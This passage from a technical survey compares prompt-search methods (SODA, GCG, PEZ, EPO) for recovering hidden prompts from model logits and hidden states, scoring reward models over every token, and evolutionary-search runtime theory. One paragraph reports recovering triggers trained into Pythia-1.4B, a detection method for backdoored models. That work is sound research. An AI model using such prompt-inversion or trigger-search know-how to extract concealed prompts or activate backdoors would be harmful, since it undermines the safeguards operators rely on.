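4. Run the model on the highest-weighted token at each position, and stop if the distance is zero.

Every 50 steps, SODA clears Adam's memory of earlier gradients but keeps the numbers being optimised. Every 1,500 steps, it also replaces those numbers with small random values, which amounts to starting an independent run.

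The main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and 1,000 prompts of random tokens for each length from one to ten tokens. The researchers chose budgets for GCG and ARCA so that each took about as long as SODA. The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly, either from the logits for a single next token or from 25 tokens of generated text without logits.

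| Method | Maximum budget | From logits | From text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 100,000 steps | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 50,000 steps, then single-token swaps | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 100,000 steps | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 700 steps with 700 candidates each | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 700 updates with 700 candidates each | 10.1% | 1.6% |

PIA first optimises free embedding vectors. It then goes through the prompt once from left to right, testing almost the whole vocabulary at each position when it has access to the logits, and keeps every improvement. Even with this pass, it failed to recover four fifths of the prompts. Testing every token at one position doesn't help much if the tokens at several other positions are also wrong.

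Longer prompts are much harder to recover. With 10,000 steps, SODA recovered every prompt of one to three tokens, 98.4 per cent of those with four and 94.7 per cent of those with five. Its overall rate was 79.5 per cent, which implies an average of about 60 per cent for prompts of six to ten tokens, even with ten times as many steps. On a separate set of realistic texts of 15 to 24 tokens, no method recovered any prompt exactly.

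The paper gives GCG's recovery rate only over all ten prompt lengths combined, where it is 11.8 per cent. If GCG recovered every one-token prompt, those would account for 10 of the 11.8 percentage points, and its average over the other nine lengths would be 2 per cent. So GCG is a weak optimiser here even when the target is informative and the prompt is short.

Part of SODA's advantage may come from restarts, since it can begin again from new random values up to 66 times in one search. The paper's version of GCG starts from one prompt and accepts a swap only if it reduces the distance, so it can't leave a local optimum. Without its resets, SODA still recovered 44.2 per cent of prompts, which suggests that restarts aren't the whole explanation. Removing the decay in step 3 lowered recovery more, to 20.0 per cent.

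The paper doesn't test an evolutionary method, though it notes that earlier genetic and particle-swarm searches were not effective at exact recovery.

### Why a dense target makes the search easier

A dense target contains more information about the original prompt than a sparse one. If the only known output is the next token "the", every prompt after which the model predicts "the" fits as well as the original. If all 50,257 logits are known, a wrong token usually changes many of them, so correcting it can bring the logits closer to the target and improve the score even if other tokens are still wrong.

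The paper measured this with searches of 1,000 steps on short prompts. Recovery rose from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent as the search received more logits. When the search received only the next token, 98.2 per cent of the prompts that appeared to solve the problem were wrong. Adding that token's logit reduced the share to 78.6 per cent, and providing the two highest logits reduced it to zero.

SODA also recovered six triggers that other researchers had trained into the model Pythia-1.4B, in fewer than 1,000 steps. Some were phrases of five unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external". EPO had failed on passwords of just two tokens, but the two tests differed in algorithm, model and available information. SODA used the logits that the model produced in response to the real trigger, whereas EPO had only a description of the resulting behaviour.

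A neuron's activation is a single number, so it is a sparser target than a full set of logits. It can still give partial reward if several words each raise it a little. A sparse autoencoder latent that is zero on most texts is closer to the password problem until the search finds a prompt that activates it. Researchers can't make the target dense by also matching the model's other activations, because they don't know what those would be at the best prompt. They could copy them from a dataset example, but the search would tend to recover that example instead of finding a stronger one.

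These experiments also show that a fluency penalty helps when the best answer is ordinary text and hurts when it is gibberish. Adding the penalty raised SODA's recovery of prompts taken from the model's own training data from 95.7 to 98.1 per cent, but lowered its recovery of random-token prompts from 79.5 to 75.3 per cent. This fits the finding by Cardoso and colleagues that fluency penalties lowered the activations GCG reached, since the most activating prompts for a neuron are often gibberish.

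### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

The problem is easier still when the search has a target for every position. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 small, using the residual-stream vectors at all ten positions as the target.

In this model, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The search can therefore find the first token from the first vector, keep it fixed while finding the second, and continue this way to the last token. There are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, but finding the tokens in order takes ten searches over 50,257 tokens each. Testing every token at every position would take only about 500,000 runs of the model.

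Słowikowski and Majewski use a continuous search to reduce that number. At each position, they adjust a free embedding vector until the model's output matches the target, for at most $K$ steps. They then test up to $C$ of the nearest real tokens, in order of distance, and keep the first that reproduces the target. If none does, they keep the nearest one.

| Steps per token, $K$ | Candidates per token, $C$ | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
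|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 s |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 s |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 s |

They attribute the last improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. With 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, recovery was about 84 per cent. The extra steps therefore account for roughly 17 points of the improvement, and the extra candidates for about 13.

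Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close to many others, so a small error in the continuous vector can make the wrong token the nearest. A wrong choice also affects every later position, because the method never goes back to correct it. Mistakes are easy to detect, because the total mismatch stayed around $10^{-11}$ for correctly recovered prompts and a single wrong token typically raised it by about ten orders of magnitude.

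SIPIT, a method Nikolaou and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks a real token at every step and rules it out if it doesn't match. It recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slowest version by Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 96 per cent at 30.6 seconds. Waiting until the end of a continuous search to test real tokens therefore made recovery slower and less successful.

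These results show how much easier a search becomes when it can confirm one token at a time, but not how well the same methods would maximise a neuron. An activation at the last token provides no separate target for the earlier tokens, so a search can't confirm the first word before choosing the second. The study didn't include GCG or an evolutionary method.

### Scoring every one-token answer

A reward model scores responses, and developers train it to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. They then use those scores to train chatbots. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000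 for those based on Gemma 2. Because every token was scored, each model's highest-scoring one-token answer is known.

In a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma, the best answer was "LOVE", with a score of 4.56. In another model from the same developer, it was "freedom". The exhaustive test also found answers that a researcher would be unlikely to think of trying. For example, the Gemma-based model gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

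The two models also differed in their lowest-scoring tokens, which were slurs and words about violence for the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of computer code for the other. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear too often in the rejected responses in the training data. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a small number scored much higher, so a few random guesses would be unlikely to find the best answers.

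Testing all pairs of tokens is impractical. At 400 model runs a second, testing 256,000 single tokens would take less than 11 minutes, but testing all the pairs would take about five years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a modified version of GCG on the Gemma-based model. The best three-token answer it found was "** LIFE.", which scored 9.45, about twice as high as the best single token. The result of the exhaustive single-token search is therefore a poor guide to how high a longer answer can score.

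They found that the original GCG often entered loops when the answer had only two to five tokens. GCG can accept a worse prompt, so its next step may return to the previous one, and the search can repeat the same two swaps indefinitely.

Short prompts make such loops more likely because there are fewer other swaps to try. With Akar's settings, a step has about a 63 per cent chance of testing any particular shortlisted swap in a two-token prompt, compared with 10 per cent in a 20-token prompt. A search can avoid loops by recording the prompts it has visited and rejecting repeats. Christian and colleagues instead adopted changes from a later variant called Faster-GCG, which they found especially important for short answers.

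For a question without the one-word limit, GCG found an answer beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**", which scored 9.68. A run from another starting text found a different answer that scored 9.34. Nobody knows how far either score is from the best possible. Running GCG on one-token answers and counting how often it finds the highest-scoring one would be more informative, but Christian and colleagues don't report such a test.

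Researchers could run the same test on neurons. Pythia-12B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring each one as a complete prompt would take about two minutes at 400 a second. The highest score would be the true maximum for one-token prompts. Running EPO and GCG from random starts would then show how often each method finds the best token, but not whether it can find several tokens that work only together.

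## Model problems in which search time can be calculated

Runtime analysis, a branch of the theory of evolutionary algorithms, uses invented objectives simple enough that researchers can calculate how many candidates a search scores, on average, before it finds the best one. The researcher knows the best answer, as in the password experiments, and also the score of every other candidate. No neuron is this simple, but each problem isolates one source of difficulty, such as a large vocabulary or a lack of partial reward, so researchers can calculate how much it lengthens the search. The examples below use prompts of 12 tokens unless another length is given, scored at 400 a second as before.

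### One point for every correct token

Suppose a prompt scores one point for each position where its token matches that of a hidden prompt of $n$ tokens. With only two possible values per position, this is OneMax, the field's standard test problem. *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing, 2016) analyses versions with $r$ values per position, which are closer to searching over prompts.

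The simplest search replaces the token at a random position with a random different one, and keeps the change unless the score falls. If $i$ positions are still wrong, a swap helps only if it picks one of them, which has a probability of $i/n$, and then draws the one right token among $r-1$ alternatives. The expected wait for the next correct token is therefore $n(r-1)/i$ swaps. If every position is wrong at the start, the waits add up to

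$$n(r-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) = n(r-1)H_n .$$

For $n = 12$, the harmonic number $H_n$ is 3.10. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search needs about 1.9 million evaluations, which take 78 minutes. The first correct token takes about 50,000 swaps and the last takes 600,000, because by then eleven out of twelve swaps land on a position that already has the correct token.

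Doerr and colleagues used scores that add up how far each value is from the right one, instead of counting correct positions. The formula stays the same, because getting closer to the right value doesn't make a uniformly random swap any more likely to hit it.

A shortlist of 512 tokens that always contains the right one replaces the factor $r-1$ with 512. This reduces the search to about 19,000 evaluations, or 48 seconds. But if the right token for one position never appears on its shortlist, the search stays at 11 correct tokens however long it runs. Even if each position's shortlist has a 95 per cent chance of containing the right token, all 12 do so only 54 per cent of the time.

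Search time depends heavily on whether a miss is temporary. Shortlists change as the rest of the prompt changes, and if the right tokens appear on them in a random tenth of the steps, the search takes ten times as long, about 190,000 evaluations. That is still a tenth of the number that unguided swaps need. For a permanent miss, the search could draw one swap in ten from the whole vocabulary, but finding a single missing token would then take about 6 million swaps. Drawing those swaps from a language model's predictions instead would reduce this to about 12,000 if the model gave the missing token a probability of 1 in 100. The punctuation tokens that Cardoso and colleagues found at the bottom of the gradient's ranking look like a permanent miss.

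OneMax leaves out most of what makes searching for prompts difficult. The right token at one position doesn't depend on the others, whereas in a language model a token that helps in one context may do nothing in another. Every OneMax prompt except the best can therefore be improved by swapping one token, so there are no local optima. One could even find the best prompt by testing the whole vocabulary at each position in turn, which takes about 300,000 evaluations because it never repeats a test. But OneMax is harder than a real search in one way, because it has only one good answer, while a neuron may respond to many prompts.

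Doerr and colleagues also found mutations that make the search much faster when the values have an order. If a mutation moves a value up or down by $j$ with a probability proportional to $1/j$, most steps are short but some are long, and the search time grows with the square of the logarithm of $r$ instead of with $r$ itself. Token numbers have no useful order, since token 4,001 may have nothing in common with token 4,000. But related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so a search could favour replacements whose embeddings are close to the current token's. This would help only if tokens with similar embeddings also produced similar activations.

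A neuron may also respond to several tokens at one position to different degrees, and most of the theory doesn't cover such scores. Adak and Witt (2025), in *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Two Generalized OneMax Problems*, studied an algorithm that stores a probability for every value at every position instead of a population. When every value counted differently, their upper bound on its search time grew with $r^3$, where $r$ is the number of values. Krejca and Witt (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax*, lowered this nearly to the bound for right-or-wrong scores, which grows roughly in proportion to $r$. For 50,000 values, $r^3$ is 2.5 billion times as large as $r$. The actual search time can be far below upper bounds like these.

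### When several tokens must change together

Jump functions are like OneMax until the search is close to the answer. In the usual version, each position holds a 0 or a 1, and the score rises with the number of ones until $k$ zeros are left. Strings with fewer zeros score badly, except the string of all ones, which scores highest. The search has to cross this valley by changing the last $k$ zeros to ones in a single mutation. An algorithm that changes one position at a time and never accepts a lower score can't cross it if $k$ is 2 or more.

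Algorithms in this literature therefore usually change each position independently with a probability of $1/n$, so any number of positions can change at once. According to Doerr and colleagues, this makes the search about 2.7 times slower on OneMax. At the edge of the valley, a mutation has to change all $k$ wrong positions and leave the others alone. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives the probability as $(1/n)^k(1-1/n)^{n-k}$ for bits. With tokens, each of the $k$ positions must also receive the one right token out of $r-1$, so the expected number of mutations becomes

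$$\frac{\bigl(n(r-1)\bigr)^k}{(1-1/n)^{\,n-k}} .$$

For 12 positions, this gives the following costs:

| Positions that must change together | Two values | Shortlist of 512 tokens | Vocabulary of 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 16,000 | 8 million |
| 2 | 344 | 90 million | 23 trillion |
| 3 | 3,800 | 510 billion | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |

At 400 evaluations a second, finding two tokens together would take 2.6 days with the shortlist and about 1,800 years with the full vocabulary. The shortlist figure assumes that both right tokens are on their lists, but the token gradient gives no basis for including them if neither helps without the other.

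The two-token password that Graham and colleagues trained into Gemma was an easier target because it could be anywhere in the text. Finding it by random sampling would take about 9 billion texts of eight tokens. With partial reward for the first word, random swaps would find that word after about 300,000 attempts and the second after another 2 million, which is about 4,000 times fewer attempts in total. Without partial reward, half the password scores the same as none of it, whereas a Jump function would give it a lower score, so a search that accepts equal scores can still pass through the halfway stage.

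A larger population doesn't reduce the search time if the algorithm uses only mutation. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed $(1+(\lambda,\lambda))$ Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) cites proofs that the standard algorithms of this type take time that grows at least as fast as $n^k$, however many parents or children they have. EPO also uses only mutation, but its slots have different fluency penalties, whereas a Jump function has a single objective.

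Making large changes more often does help with bit strings. In *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017), the number of changed positions follows a heavy-tailed distribution, so large changes are still rare but far less rare than usual. This mutation crossed a valley requiring eight simultaneous changes at least 2,000 times faster than standard mutation for strings of 20 to 150 bits. The room for improvement is large because standard mutation changes exactly eight positions of a long string only about once in 110,000 attempts. The heavy-tailed distribution would help very little when two tokens in a 12-token prompt must change, because standard mutation already changes exactly two positions 19 per cent of the time. Nearly all the search time is spent drawing the right tokens, and rewriting by a language model reduces that time.

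The calculation also assumes that only one point beyond the valley is good enough. If 1,000 different pairs of names would activate a latent, the search time falls by a factor of 1,000. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) studies a version with many better strings beyond the valley and finds that the ranking of algorithms can reverse. On ordinary Jump functions, a method that changes more positions after it gets stuck is somewhat faster than heavy-tailed mutation. On some of the new functions, it is slower by an arbitrarily large power of $n$. Jump functions therefore help explain why searches that need simultaneous changes are slow, but they are a poor guide to which mutation works best on a neuron.

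### How near-copies fill a population

Takeover time is the number of generations that selection needs to fill a population with copies of its best member, if mutation and crossover add nothing new. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated it for several selection rules. In a tournament of size $s$, the algorithm draws $s$ members at random and copies the best of them. The copy comes from a worse member only if all $s$ are worse, so if worse members make up a share $q$ of the population, their share in the next generation is $q^s$. In a population of eight with tournaments of two, the share falls from 88 per cent to 77, 59, 34 and 12 per cent. The best member thus takes over in about four generations. For a population of size $M$, the general formula is

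$$t^* \approx \frac{\ln M + \ln \ln M}{\ln s} .$$

With 60 members, takeover takes about eight generations. Under fitness-proportional selection, the rule Alzantot and colleagues used for their 60 texts, it takes about 245 generations if scores are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Selection alone would therefore hardly narrow the population in their 20 generations.

The evolutionary loop for prompts can select far more strongly. If each of eight prompts has 32 children and the best eight of all 256 survive, one prompt can take over in a single iteration. This happens when at least eight of its children score higher than every child of the other prompts. Each child differs from its parent in only one token, so two prompts whose most recent common ancestor is $g$ iterations back differ in at most $2g$ positions. Variety can return as these differences accumulate, but only if takeovers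 don't recur every few iterations.

This can be slower with real prompts, because most swaps damage a strong prompt, and its children may then score lower than those of other prompts. A population can also narrow even if no prompt is better than the rest. Some members leave more copies than others by chance, until the whole population descends from one member. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, call this genetic drift, or selection noise. It would also affect a password search, where nearly all prompts without the password have similar scores.

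In *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, Rudolph recommends rules that never lose the best member but spread its copies slowly, so that the algorithm can test more alternatives before those copies take over. Some simple rules can lose the best member. For example, if the better of two random members replaces a third random member, the best member dies out in almost half of all runs.

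Goldberg and Deb warn that takeover means only that one member has beaten the others that happened to be in the population, not that the search has found the best possible answer. After takeover, new candidates must come mainly from mutation.

### When crossover and diversity help

Crossover can cross a valley that mutation alone crosses very slowly. Take strings of ten bits and a valley of width 2. A population at the edge of the valley might contain 0011111111 and 1111111100, which each have two zeros, in different places. If a coin toss decides which parent supplies each bit, the child has a 1 in 16 chance of receiving a one at all four positions where the parents differ, which gives the best string, all ones. For a valley of width $k$, two parents at the edge with no zeros in common produce the best string with probability $1/4^k$, regardless of the string's length.

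The population needs such a pair first, and near-copies don't provide it. Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) showed in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* that crossover can help create one. Suppose the parents are 0011111111 and 0101111111, which share a zero in the first position. The child has a 1 in 4 chance of being 0111111111, which is inside the valley. Mutation may then turn any of the nine ones into a zero. One possible result is 0111111011, which is back at the edge of the valley and has a zero where neither parent had one. Two slightly different strings can therefore lead to a rapid increase in the population's variety.

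For $k = 4$, mutation alone takes time that grows as $n^4$. Dang and colleagues proved that crossover has an upper bound of order $n^3 \log n$ with no rule to keep the population varied, and of order $n^3$ if the algorithm removes duplicates. With fitness sharing, or with a rule that keeps strings as different as possible, the bound fell to order $n \log n$, and a population of two was enough. Removing exact duplicates helps much less because near-duplicates remain. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the $(\mu+1)$ Genetic Algorithm* (2023) found that the population stays varied for longer than the earlier proof had shown, and used this to derive larger speed-ups from crossover.

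These results rely on each position having only two possible values. If one parent has the wrong bit at a position and the other parent has a different bit there, the second bit must be right. With 50,000 possible tokens, a token that differs from a wrong one is almost always wrong too, so two different prompts don't necessarily contain each other's missing parts. Crossover can supply those parts only if each parent already holds something that selection favours, such as a complete phrase. A rule that only makes prompts as different as possible would mostly collect different wrong tokens.

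*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out another way in which Jump functions make crossover look more effective than it is. Successful crossover generally makes the population less varied, because the improved child spreads and replaces the parents. This does no harm on a Jump function, since the run ends as soon as one child crosses the valley. A search for a strong prompt may have to cross several valleys and build up new variety after each one.

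### How many independent runs?

If one run succeeds with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^R .$$

EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases. At that rate, ten runs would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it, and 58 runs would have a 95 per cent chance. But the rate is estimated from only about 50 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 15 per cent, so a 95 per cent chance of success could take between 19 and 186 runs.

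The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Suppose that searches succeed 10 per cent of the time on half of all latents and never on the other half, perhaps because the right token is never on the shortlist. The average success rate is 5 per cent, but 58 runs per latent would solve only half of them, and more runs would not help. If runs on one latent keep failing, changing the mutation may therefore help more than starting another run.

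Repeating runs can't make up for a tiny $p$ either. A run that scores 12,800 random eight-token texts has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of finding a two-token password, so a 95 per cent chance of success would take about 2 million runs.

The same formula works for a neuron's activation, which has no clear line between success and failure, if runs are ranked by the activation they reach. The chance that the best of $R$ runs is among the top tenth of all possible runs is $1 - 0.9^R$. It takes 5 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one result in the top half, 11 for the top quarter and 29 for the top tenth. These numbers are the same whatever the distribution of a neuron's results.

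The activation gained by repeating a search and keeping the best result depends on how much the results vary between runs. The 60 runs on the "for example" neuron reached activations between 2.4 and 10.2. If the results follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.7. The best of ten runs would then exceed an average run by about 2.6, and the best of 60 by about 3.9, so the first nine extra runs would add twice as much as the next fifty. If most runs found the same activation and a few found a much higher one, the later runs could add far more.

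### One long run or many short ones?

A fair comparison divides a fixed budget among the runs. On OneMax, dividing the budget greatly lowers the chance of success, because there are no local optima to escape and each restart discards progress. With a perfect 512-token shortlist, one run of 19,000 evaluations finds all 12 tokens about 58 per cent of the time. If the budget is split into ten runs of 1,900 evaluations, each run finds about three correct tokens, and the chance that any of them finds all 12 is about one in a million.

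The opposite happens if most runs get stuck early. The following invented example has a budget of 3,000 iterations:

| Length of each run | Success per run | Number of runs | Success within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 30 | 45% |
| 300 | 9% | 10 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 3 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 18% | 1 | 18% |

Runs of 100 iterations are too short to benefit from a good start, and runs of 3,000 use most of their iterations on bad starts. The best run length minimises the ratio of run length to success probability. Here it is 300 iterations, with a ratio of about 3,300.

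In practice, nobody knows the success probabilities before the search. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that one fixed schedule does nearly as well without them. It uses runs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 units and continues in the same pattern. Short runs are more frequent than long ones, so each length receives about the same total time. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) explains that the schedule takes at most a time of order $\ell \log \ell$, where $\ell$ is the shortest expected time possible with full knowledge of the success probabilities. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies such schedules to robot motion planning, notes that this bound is the best possible in the worst case.

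The theorem applies to algorithms that stop when they find a correct answer, but a search for high activations has no correct answer at which to stop. A researcher can define one by choosing a target, such as an activation ratio above 1. The schedule then minimises the time to reach that target, not the time to find the strongest prompt. The theorem also requires independent restarts, so neither the schedule nor the formula for $R$ independent runs applies to EPO's collapse restart.

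### What it means for a search to converge

"Convergence" can mean that the members of a population have become nearly identical, that a search has reached a local optimum, or that it has reached the global optimum, which is the best possible prompt.

None of the other conditions implies the global one, and the first two can occur separately. Eight near-copies of one prompt may still have thousands of improving swaps that the search hasn't tried. Conversely, ADAPT's groups could each be stuck at a different local optimum, so the population would be varied but no single swap would improve any of its prompts.

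A researcher can check the first condition by counting shared tokens. Checking for a local optimum means testing all 600,000 single swaps, which takes the 26 minutes estimated earlier. Testing a random sample of 10,000 swaps takes 25 seconds and gives partial evidence. If none of them is an improvement, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 180 of the 600,000 are improvements. A researcher can practically check for a global optimum only on problems with a known answer.

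Elitism, the rule of always keeping the best candidate found, prevents the best score from falling, but the score may still stop rising at any point. Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that a standard genetic algorithm without elitism never converges to the global optimum, whatever its starting population, because mutation can always destroy the best string after the algorithm finds it. Versions with elitism do converge to the optimum. In *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, Rudolph extended the theory beyond bits and real numbers, so it can cover tokens too.

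The proof holds only if mutation can eventually turn any string into any other, and it gives no useful limit on the search time. If each token changes with a probability of 1 in 12, the chance of turning a completely wrong prompt into the best one in a single mutation is about 1 in $10^{69}$. Drawing whole prompts at random also finds the best one eventually, and the chance per draw is higher, at about 1 in $10^{56}$. With single-token swaps, the guarantee no longer holds, because an elitist search at a local optimum rejects every swap and stays there forever.

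GCG isn't elitist, so it moves to the best new candidate even if that candidate is worse than the current prompt. Suppose it searches for the hidden 12-token prompt with 32 candidates per step and perfect shortlists. Once it has 11 correct tokens, a step has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the last one. In about 6 per cent of steps, all 32 candidates replace a correct token, and GCG has to accept one of them. These losses make the whole search take roughly three times as many evaluations as it would if GCG kept its current prompt unless a candidate was at least as good. Storing the best prompt separately doesn't avoid this delay, because the search still continues from the worse one.
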